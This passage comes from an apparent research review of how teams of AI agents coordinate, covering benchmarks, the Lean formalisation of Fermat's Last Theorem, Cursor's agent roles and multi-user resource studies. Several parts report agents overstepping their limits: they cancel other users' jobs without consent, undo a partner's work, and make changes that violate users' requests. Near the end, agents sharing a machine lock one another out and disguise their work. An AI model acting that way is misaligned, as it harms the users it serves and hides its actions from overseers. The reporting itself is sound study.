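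Seeing a partner's work without knowing its purpose can do harm. Mediratta and colleagues had agents work in turn and sometimes showed them the history of earlier edits, expecting this to protect the first agent's work. But agents who saw the history removed at least half of their predecessor's new lines in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% without it. Judging from the records, agents often mistook those lines for a failed attempt at their own task.

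About a third of the messages were never read, and only about 22% reached the recipient before its first edit. This was partly because these agents had to run a command to read their messages. But the pairs in *CooperBench* still struggled when messages were delivered straight into their prompts, so late reading can't be the whole explanation.

Agreements also often failed to prevent merge conflicts. On contradictory tasks with ordinary messages, 59% of conversations ended in a concrete agreement, for example on names or on who would edit what. But 61% of the runs with an agreement produced a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. Often the agents agreed on a design without making one of them responsible for writing it, so both implemented it in their own copies, in slightly different text.

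Agents that knew each other's requests assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85% of conversations. These runs passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% when nobody owned the code, but there were only about seven runs without an owner. In 15% of conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, leaving a single agent to do the work.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

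Later scores on the same benchmark look much better. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be broken and compared systems on the other 469. The best published pair without a leader, whose members could also use the version-control program Git, solved 59.1%. A team with a lead agent solved 74.4%. Relic, in which two equal agents work under rules that a program enforces, solved 79.1%.

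These figures can't be compared with the original 28%. The systems had different tools and possibly different models, and removing broken tasks raises every score. If GPT-5 failed on all the broken tasks, its original results without them would become 39% for pairs and 67% for a single agent.

A smaller comparison used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. Of 47 tasks, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair under Relic solved 28. The ordinary pair solved half as many tasks as the single agent, about the same proportional drop as with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Relic's lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be chance, but its lead of 15 over the ordinary pair is substantial.

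Newer models seem to write better messages. *CooperBench* found many vague, repetitive or wrong messages, whereas 88% of Opus 4.8's conversations on contradictory tasks dealt with the code both agents needed to change. The gap between one agent and two was still large. The comparisons that held the model fixed didn't use the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't rule out a more recent improvement.

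### A rule for each failure

A fairly simple rule could have prevented each kind of failure, at the cost of some of the agents' freedom.

| Cause | Example | Rule or role | Decision taken from the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak communication | Nobody answers a question about the approach | Answer every question before the next edit | When to read and reply |
| Broken commitment | The promised check is missing | Work counts as finished only when tests pass on the merged program | When its own work is done |
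| Wrong expectation | B writes its own version of A's pattern | Each definition has one owner, and only the owner edits it | Whether to change code that its feature needs |
| Knowledge split between agents | Both agents change the same Ansible function | The second agent starts from the first agent's finished code | When to start |

In the Jinja task, Agent 1 could have owned the parameter list. Agent 2 would then have sent it the line for `reverse` and had no reason to guess the default of `case_sensitive`. But Agent 2 could not have finished its feature alone, and an owner that ignored messages would have blocked it.

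Working in turn would have avoided the guess without any messages, because Agent 2 would have seen `False` in the code. But working in turn needs a safeguard, since a later agent may undo earlier work. On contradictory tasks, the second Opus 4.8 agent removed at least half of the first agent's new lines in 23% of handovers. The first request survived in only 37% of those runs, compared with 73% of the others. If the second agent had to keep the first agent's tests passing, it would notice most such losses, but it could no longer freely rewrite code it considers wrong.

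Agents sometimes invent such rules themselves. In successful runs, *CooperBench* found pairs that divided the features differently, reserved exact ranges of lines, or settled a dispute by having one agent set out two complete plans and the other pick one. These pairs gave up the same freedoms voluntarily, but they were rare.

In Relic, agents propose a rule after repeated trouble, and if the team approves it, a program applies it to later work. One such rule requires current test results before the team accepts a change to a shared interface. To test enforcement in a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave a finished set of rules to new agents working on other software. The agents passed 25.4% of the checks without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when a program also enforced them. Enforcement thus added about 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6).

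## Large agent teams working on one project

In 2026 some very large teams of agents finished very hard projects, even though two agents often fail to agree on a single line of code. The most striking examples are two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September and November.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Human proofs skip steps that experts find obvious and rely on centuries of published results, but a Lean proof must include everything that isn't already in a formal library such as Mathlib, the main one for Lean. Mathematicians expected formalising Fermat's Last Theorem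 to take years.

### Eleven days on a shared graph

The first team of dozens of Claude agents worked from 7 to 17 August 2026. In earlier, failed attempts, according to Anthropic, the agents had some success at first but quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University and their collaborators had built for many agents working on one proof.

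*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents can't simply share the files of a large proof. When one file changes, Lean has to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with each other. A human maintainer or a lead agent can review and merge the changes, but then everyone has to wait for the reviewer.

Prove2Me stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after it is posted. An agent can then prove a theorem using other theorems that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the unproved ones, each of which becomes a task that any agent can take. Once agents have proved them all, the platform marks the original theorem as proved. The sketches form a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements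 it depends on.

Chen and colleagues use the example of the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Huang proved in 2019. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. If someone picks more than half of them, at least one of the picked corners must have √n or more neighbours that are also picked. The main sketch reduces this to three lemmas about matrices and their eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions:

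1. A particular 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix describes which corners of the cube are neighbours. Half of its eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n.
2. If someone deletes rows and the matching columns from a symmetric N × N matrix until it is m × m, its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the original matrix's eigenvalue number N − m + 1, counting down from the largest.
3. In any matrix of this kind, some corner has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue.

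Suppose 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners remain. Then N − m + 1 is 2ⁿ − (2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1) + 1, or 2ⁿ⁻¹. By the first lemma, eigenvalue number 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the original matrix is still √n. By the second, the smaller matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n, and by the third, one of the remaining corners has at least √n neighbours. An agent can prove the second lemma without knowing that the project involves cubes.

A sketch can also rely on a false statement, and agents can submit disproofs as well as proofs. In the Sensitivity project, one agent's sketch relied on a theorem that a second agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and that version completed the branch.

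Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the August run, reports that agents there also usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, which caught several false statements early. They checked each other's plans too. On the third day, an agent abandoned its route to one result because another agent had found a mistake in the route. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a lemma marked as a few days' work depended on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project had estimated would take months.

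The agents were not good at predicting how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main steps. They finished it that evening. The bad forecast probably did little harm, because the agents could see from the graph what was proved and what was ready to work on. Three agents noted the result in their reasoning within about four minutes of the platform marking it as proved.

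Tianyi Peng, who ran the project and helped design Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Humans wrote no mathematics or Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof used 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory where Peng's group works, credits Prove2Me with making the proof possible. The failed attempts are reasonable evidence for this, since the agents' main trouble was losing track of the project, which the graph tracked for them. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, and the successful run could build on earlier work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

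### A thousand agents with ordinary tools

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering it. One lead agent and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove: the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas the first team had already proved. Under the instructions, the lead was to split up the problem and assign the parts, while helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask questions when a task was unclear.

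Each agent had its own Git branch and its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no internet access. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. A database suits a team of this size because many agents can write to it at once. Agents submitted their proofs to the main branch, where an automatic grader checked them. A separate program screened every command and file edit before it took effect.

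Hardware, as well as coordination, limited team size. When the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Martin's team therefore gave each agent its own virtual machine.

The thousand agents finished in 28.7 hours. The table compares the two runs.

| | August run, published in September | Run published in November |
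| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Starting material | The goal in one line, plus existing Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, a route in one sentence, 47 proved lemmas and Mathlib |
| Division of work | Any agent could split a statement | The lead split the problem and assigned parts |
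| Finding and claiming work | Agents looked up unproved statements in the graph | Helpers took work from the lead and claimed tasks in the database |
| Checking | Agents reviewed statements, and Lean checked proofs | Agents checked proofs in Lean, and a grader checked them again |
| Outside steering | Occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders to the lead of the time left, with encouragement to continue |
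| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | About a seventh as much |

### Where the extra speed came from

Eleven days is 264 hours, so the second run was about nine times as fast. It used a third of the tokens and produced them about three times as quickly, at 70 million an hour compared with 23 million.

A much larger team would be expected to produce output faster, and the newer model also writes up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The increase is still small for so many agents. Even if the first team had as many as 100 agents, each wrote about three times as many tokens an hour as an agent in the second team. The helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean, for the lead, or for lemmas that other helpers were still proving.

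The saving in tokens is harder to explain, because nearly everything that changed could have contributed to it. A newer model may make fewer failed attempts. The 47 lemmas removed some of the work, but it's hard to tell how much from their number, since a single lemma can rest on thousands of smaller results. The agents also didn't have to find the main intermediate results, because they were given 59 milestones, chosen by someone who could consult a finished formal proof.

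Milestones also give agents a shared convention. Chen and colleagues point out that agents without a common target often formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, so nobody can combine their work. Alice and Bob had the same problem with the light in Cat and Dog. The second team received its 60 most important statements already written, with their definitions, so its agents did not have to agree on how to write them.

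It's also unclear whether the second team had the looser structure. Martin's team removed Prove2Me's strict rules for recording work, but it added a hierarchy. In August, any agent could split a statement, whereas in the later run that was the lead's job. If the organisation contributed to the saving, the cause could be the lead, the database, or the removal of Prove2Me's requirement to write a standard description for every theorem.

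To measure the effect of Prove2Me or of a lead, someone would have to run one model several times on the same starting material, with and without each. In a case study by Chen and colleagues, six agents on Prove2Me formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, in 151,000 lines. Another group had earlier used 30,000 agents to formalise a combinatorics textbook in a week, in 130,000 lines. Prove2Me appears far more efficient, but its six agents also ran on newer models, and Chen and colleagues write that their data can't separate the effect of Prove2Me from that of the newer models.

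The November run shows that a specialised graph is no longer necessary for this theorem, at least for a team with that head start. The agents still needed some shared record outside their own contexts, and the database provided part of what the graph had provided for the first team.

### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried several ways of organising agents on software projects that run for weeks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the failures of each design led to the next.

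At first, all the agents had equal status. Each looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held locks for too long or didn't release them. Some failed while holding a lock, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. By Amdahl's law, a team of twenty would be that slow if 30% to 47% of its work couldn't run in parallel.

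Carlini's sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000 in model fees. They had less trouble with locks because each task had its own lock, so an agent claiming one task didn't hold up an agent claiming another.

Cursor then replaced the locks with a simpler rule. Any agent could read the shared record at any time, but its change would fail if the record had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, partly because agents no longer had locks to forget. But the agents became cautious, avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for finishing a feature. The code kept changing for long periods without getting much better.

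A shared goal could lead each agent to leave the hardest part of the project to the others if nobody is assigned to it. A small repair and a month's work on the hardest part both count as contributions, but an agent that attempts the hardest part is more likely to have nothing to hand in.

The third design gave agents static roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start more planners for particular areas. Workers take a task and finish it without coordinating with one another or considering the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue. Each new cycle starts fresh because agents that run for too long tend to drift. Lin reports that this design solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of workers change the same branch with few conflicts.

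Cursor also removed the integrator, an agent that handled quality control and resolved conflicts between the workers' changes. The integrator created more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Chen and colleagues object to central reviewers of proofs for much the same reason.

The new roles got the agents to attempt a hard project together and keep working on it. The planners and workers spent nearly a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, saying the browser "kind of works". Six months later, Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, called the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

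Lin's account is a history rather than an experiment. Cursor also changed its models and prompts along the way, and Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them. Better prompts might have led the agents to take on hard tasks. The failures are still informative, particularly the second, because the project made no progress even after the agents had stopped colliding.

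Cursor has since made the division stricter. According to The Decoder, planners in its newer system don't write code and workers don't plan. Cursor says a lone agent has to keep track of both the goal and the current task, while a team can divide them. This argument for roles differs from the one behind MetaGPT's job titles, because the benefit comes from what each agent can leave out of its context, and a worker needn't be any better at coding than a planner.

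### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with much less structure. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in fifteen open-source programs and to review each other's findings. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post to a shared forum. A separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that didn't communicate and each searched an assigned section of the code.

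| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | About 100,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | About 310,000 |

The agents with the forum found more than twelve times as many flaws using about four times as many tokens. Their longer run doesn't explain why they used fewer tokens per flaw, because they kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. At that rate, they would have found about 64 in the first 6.5 million tokens.

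Much of the difference comes from where the agents looked. The independent agents had to concentrate on each program's core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. The swarm used about 200,000 tokens for each flaw it found in the core directories, if all of its tokens are counted, including those it used elsewhere. Anthropic considers this comparable with the independent agents' rate, which is fair because one side of the comparison rests on only 21 flaws. The swarm's clearest advantage was therefore that it could choose where to search. Independent agents might have done much better with the same freedom, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

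The independent agents found 21 flaws, 12 of which the swarm also found, so adding their search would have contributed nine more flaws to the swarm's list of 266. Anthropic still describes the two methods as largely complementary, because they found only 12 flaws in common.

All 45 agents started with the same prompt, but they learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future. The experiment can't show how much specialisation helped, because the agents also had the forum, peer review and a wider area to search.

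Copies of a model don't always spread out like this. In another Anthropic experiment, each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, and over half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents could communicate in both experiments. One difference is that the arbiter in the bug search accepted only new flaws, so an agent gained nothing by finding one that another agent had already reported, whereas a second ray tracer was still an impressive program. If that difference explains the result, the rule about what counted as a contribution helped prevent duplicate work, as assigned roles do elsewhere.

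### When the parts depend on each other

An agent that misses a bug doesn't delay the others. But when Anthropic asked swarms of agents to build a fantasy game, each part of the game had to work with the rest. All the games were bad, however the agents were organised.

Anthropic also measured how the agents worked together, using five models and teams of 10 to 80 agents. It measured the share of pull requests, or proposed changes, that the agents merged into the main program. It also measured code sharing, which is high for an agent that mostly makes small contributions to files written by others and zero for one that works only on its own files.

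Agents on the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned the changes. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and merged few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but they did so by working largely on separate files, with little collaboration. Only agents on Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared code.

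Code can merge without conflicts and still not work. The Sonnet 5 agents worked together better but still didn't make a good game, partly because the models are poor judges of what makes a game good. No way of organising the agents would fix that.

Agents can sometimes work well while keeping to their own files. Prove2Me requires this, since every statement and every proof has a separate file. This is enough for a proof because the statements determine how the pieces fit. A game has no equivalent for fitting its combat system to its map, so the agents have to keep agreeing on that as both change.

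### What a reliable checker makes unnecessary

In the Jinja task, Agent 2 had to guess a default value in code it couldn't see. A Lean statement, by contrast, contains every detail that another proof can rely on, and on Prove2Me nobody can change it afterwards. An agent that uses a lemma doesn't have to predict how another agent will prove it, or whether that agent is competent. Two agents that prove the same lemma waste some effort, but they can't break each other's work.

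Reliable checking also lets a project use much less reliable agents. If an agent's attempts at a lemma succeed 40% of the time and its failures all lead to the same wrong answer, extra votes under MAKER's voting rule would make the outcome worse. With a checker that accepts only correct proofs, agents can keep trying until a proof passes, which takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 independent attempts on average. At that rate, all 29,511 theorems in the first Fermat proof would take about 74,000 attempts. Without a checker, the chance of getting them all right on the first try would be practically zero.

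If the chance of success is too low, an agent does better to split the lemma into easier ones than to keep trying. At one in a thousand, it would need a thousand attempts on average. Lean can check the split as well as the proofs, by verifying that the smaller statements imply the larger one. MAKER's designers had to work out the division in advance, and ordinary planners can divide a task wrongly without anyone noticing until the end.

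A team with this kind of checker has little need for a standing reviewer or an integrator, and it doesn't need specialists the others can trust. Someone still has to take on the difficult parts, as Cursor found. In the first Fermat run, the researcher's instructions directed the agents to important theorems. In the second, the lead assigned the work and automatic reminders prompted it to continue. The bug hunters needed none of this, because they had plenty of places to look across fifteen separate programs and didn't have to find any particular flaw.

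Other kinds of work have weaker checkers. The arbiter in the bug search was a language model and could make mistakes, so the count of 266 depends on its judgement. Tests for a compiler or a browser cover only the cases someone thought to include. The design of a game, like the company plans in Dochkina's experiment, may have no objective test, so a team has to rely on the opinion of an agent or a person.

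Even Lean checks only that a proof proves its statement, and the statement can be too weak, leave out a condition or mean something its author didn't intend. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the mathematics they were supposed to express. Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually safe from this problem because its statement fits on one line and a program confirmed that the agents' version matched the one in Mathlib. The thousands of intermediate statements could be odd as long as they led to a proof of the theorem.

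For other projects, Prove2Me requires a person to approve the main theorem, its definitions and the milestones before the agents begin. To help people who don't read Lean, a separate agent translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, and the person compares the translation with that source. The agents can then add any number of intermediate lemmas without further approval.

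## Agents that serve different users

Everyone working on the Fermat proofs wanted to prove the same theorem, and the 45 agents looking for bugs all had the same prompt. Agents are less likely to share a goal when several people each send their own agent to use a shared resource, such as a computing budget, a codebase or a group food order. Each agent may serve its user sensibly while the group gets a worse result than it could have.

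Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program:

- **Computing budget.** Groups of 4, 8 or 16 researchers run jobs overnight on a shared allowance of tokens that is too small for all of them.
- **Merge queue.** Four developers each want a change merged before a software release, but the shared test machines can't check all four in time.
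- **Clinic.** Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. An agent has to take a routine patient's slot and find that patient another one. Each of 17 to 52 agents acts for one caller.
- **Group orders.** Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food cart with a spending limit, or split the price of a booking. One of them makes a request that affects what the others can have.

The first, third and fourth settings make up a public benchmark, MAMUBench, with 74 scenarios. The merge queue adds three more.

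The users are simulated too. Each sends an opening message. Later replies come mostly from a script, and a language model writes some of the rest. In the group orders, users tell their agents to make any decisions without waiting for a reply, so the agents can't resolve a difficulty by asking their users, as they often could in real life.

In each scenario, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team that had one agent per user to a single agent that served everyone. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives results for the two Claude models, whose teams could exchange messages.

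| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: single agent, team | Sonnet 5: single agent, team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible plan | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |
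| Group orders | Orders that honour the one user's request | 88%, 44% | 75%, 37% |

The values of the jobs and changes are somewhat arbitrary. Paliskara and colleagues rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority, and the number of scenarios that the single agent won barely changed.

### A budget that nobody rations

In one budget scenario, Nadia has 40 jobs that supply the evidence for Monday's decision on a product launch. Viktor has 10 runs for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks and says to drop as many as necessary. Rosa has one large job in two stages and says Friday would be fine. Together they need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

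Anyone who reads all four messages can find a sensible plan. Nadia's jobs take 72 million tokens, and the remaining 28 million are enough for five of Viktor's runs at 5.4 million each. Omar and Rosa have already said they can do without.

But each agent starts with only its own user's message, and all the jobs start automatically. They take 900 minutes at the planned speed, so together they use 288/900 = 0.32 million tokens a minute. If nobody stops any of them, the budget runs out after about five hours, with every job roughly a third done and almost nothing finished, so doing nothing is close to the worst choice. Teams that couldn't exchange messages reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

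Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, so the larger teams had fewer active agents, about 1.6 compared with 2.6. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Teams scored below the single agent most consistently at 8 and 16 users, and their lower scores were closely associated with tokens spent on unfinished jobs. The jobs also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole decline.

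Any agent could cancel any job, because the system didn't check who owned it. GPT and Qwen agents stopped another user's job without agreement or notice between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the owner had agreed, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, because the takeovers rationed the budget. However, the score measures the group's total, which may not matter to a user whose job was cancelled.

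Agents can also overload a shared resource by sending it too many requests. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### A leader or a list of priorities

To improve the budget teams, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it gave advice while the users' agents kept their controls. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value per token used, both also beat the single agent in teams of 4 and 8, but not in the largest teams.

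The comparison with the single agent is not quite fair. Every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the single agent's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". The lead may have done better because its instructions were clearer. The exact gains are also uncertain because technical errors removed many runs, including 121 of Sonnet 5's 200 four-user runs with a lead that ranked jobs by value and had sole control.

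The merge queue separates the role from the instructions better. In its hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes on a single test machine, but only 105 minutes remain. The best plan drops one change so that the other three can finish. In one case, the dropped change is a documentation fix that could wait. The table shows the value of the changes merged under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
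| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 79% | 79% |
| Team without a lead | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead and no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| No lead, written principles for agreeing on an order | 81% | 58% |
| No lead, agents know the release manager's order | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the last change must drop out | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |

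Appointing a lead without guidance made matters worse, perhaps because the other agents waited for decisions while the test machine stood idle. Settling which change mattered most and which would give way helped, with or without a lead. The rows with a stated order rest on only four or five runs each, so the drop from 97% to 83% for Opus 5 may be chance. The agents in those runs were also told the order, which the single agent had to work out for itself.

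Every lead in the budget tests came with instructions about priorities, so those tests can't show that a lead alone would have helped. One explanation consistent with the results is that rationing the budget was nobody's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found a similar problem in teams that built software and wrote consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check the whole product for safety problems, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably fix this. A designated safety lead did, and so did a coordinating agent that published a document of safety requirements. In both studies, either a role or a written standard could get the neglected work done.

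### Requests that arrive too late

Some of the group orders involve no real conflict. In one, four colleagues share a food order with a $92 limit. Darius has coeliac disease and would normally need an expensive dish from a certified gluten-free kitchen. His notes say not to spend the group's money on that, because two gluten-free side dishes are a fine dinner for him. An order that respects his wish and gives everyone else a proper meal costs $91.90.

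Teams met such requests about half as often as a single agent did. Across four models, the agent that placed the order was sent the request in 94% to 99% of runs that ended in an order, but the request was in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. In this setting, an agent receives new messages only when its current turn ends, so it may finish ordering before it sees the request. Orders met the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not.

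Paliskara and colleagues took runs that had failed and repeated them with different repairs. The table gives the share that then honoured the request.

| Repair | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain rerun) | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The platform blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each person's items and approval from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

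Nearly half of Opus 5's failures disappeared on a plain rerun, so chance plays a large part. Compared with a plain rerun, the blocking rule improved results by 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Seeing the request may not explain all of this improvement. By one estimate, gains of about 10 points for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5 remained after accounting for whether the request was in context, perhaps because the pause gave other agents time to correct the cart.

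Even agents that had a user's request sometimes disregarded it. In 65% to 77% of team runs, at least one agent made a change that violated the request and left that user worse off, such as removing an item the user had asked for. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such changes. In 58% of Opus 5's runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's, an agent also made a claim about a person, such as a preference or a health condition, without support from anything it had read. A language model identified these claims, again without a check against human judgement. It's not clear that either behaviour caused the poor orders.

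Written rules helped less than one might expect from the effects of enforcement. Paliskara and colleagues gave agents house rules, including one against changing another person's items without a message from that person's agent. The share of orders that honoured the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But agents still made over 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items before receiving any such message, and unsupported claims were about as common as without the rules.

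### Urgent patients and reluctant agents

In the clinic, written instructions worked much better. One of its patients, Dennis, takes the blood thinner warfarin and calls one agent to postpone next week's blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put Dennis on an antibiotic. Neither call is urgent by itself, but according to his chart, he needs the test that day if he is put on a new medicine that interacts with warfarin.

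When facts were scattered like this, teams scored lower than the single agent for all five models, by 8 points for Qwen3.8-max and by 36 for GPT-5.6-sol. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's gap shrank to 4 points. Opus 5's stayed at 12, so something other than scattered facts caused it. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 missed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. Its agents had often booked the patient for a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment.

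Messages didn't help Opus 5 either. Its teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without them and 69.5% with them on the same runs. Agents could already pass on facts through the shared patient notes, so they needed messages less than the budget teams did.

The most effective set of instructions told every agent to find urgent patients a slot that day, to act on news that came through another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Much of what looked like poor coordination was therefore reluctance to displace a routine patient. The single agent scored 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions, and might also have improved with them. The clinic slightly favours the single agent, because its developers selected scenarios in which a single Sonnet 5 agent could reach 80%.

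### Why a role suited the budget and a rule suited the order

Rationing a budget takes judgement, because it means comparing Nadia's launch evidence with Rosa's experiment, and no simple program can do that from a list of jobs. A lead has the authority to make the comparison, and the users' agents have a reason to report to the lead. Requiring every agent to read its messages would not determine whose jobs to stop.

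In the group order, one agent already had the final decision, because the agent that opened the cart placed the order. Giving that power to a designated lead only changed which agent ordered too early. A program can also check exactly whether an agent has unread messages, without knowing what the messages contain or what anyone wants. A rule based on this check works for agents with different goals, as Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws do.

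Of the two repairs, the blocking rule burdens the agents and their users much less than requiring every agent's approval. It only removes the agents' choice of when to order. Users lose a little time, which matters if the restaurant is about to stop taking orders. If every agent must approve, one agent that never replies can hold up everyone's dinner.

A lead with sole control leaves the users' agents almost no decisions about the jobs. An advisory lead leaves them more, because they can still act for themselves. Either way, some users get nothing, and the instruction to rank by value includes an explicit statement that this is normal. Omar and Rosa would probably accept that outcome. But the ranking depends on users describing their work honestly, as these simulated users did. A real researcher who knows that the lead favors whatever sounds most important has a reason to exaggerate.

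A further step is to give all the users a single agent. In the group orders, that agent could read everyone's notes, including those about their health. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent serving several people must handle private information and conflicting objectives. Two companies negotiating a contract would mind sharing an agent, though colleagues ordering dinner may not.

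### Conflicting orders and mistaken hostility

Paliskara and colleagues chose scenarios that left room for a compromise. Anthropic studied a harsher case in its August 2026 report. Three copies of a model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and watched the agents for four hours.

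With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their work to protect it. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut out the rest or didn't end at all. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce. In some runs, one agent refused to give way and the others withdrew.

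The more capable Mythos agents often locked the others out before making truces with them. Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make an agent more cooperative, and can let it take forceful action sooner.

The goals did conflict, because the program could not end up in three languages at once. But the agents also mistook contradictory instructions for hostility. Those that worked out the real cause could stop fighting, apologise and clean up. They still had no way to know which language was right, and in many of the truces they asked a human to step in.

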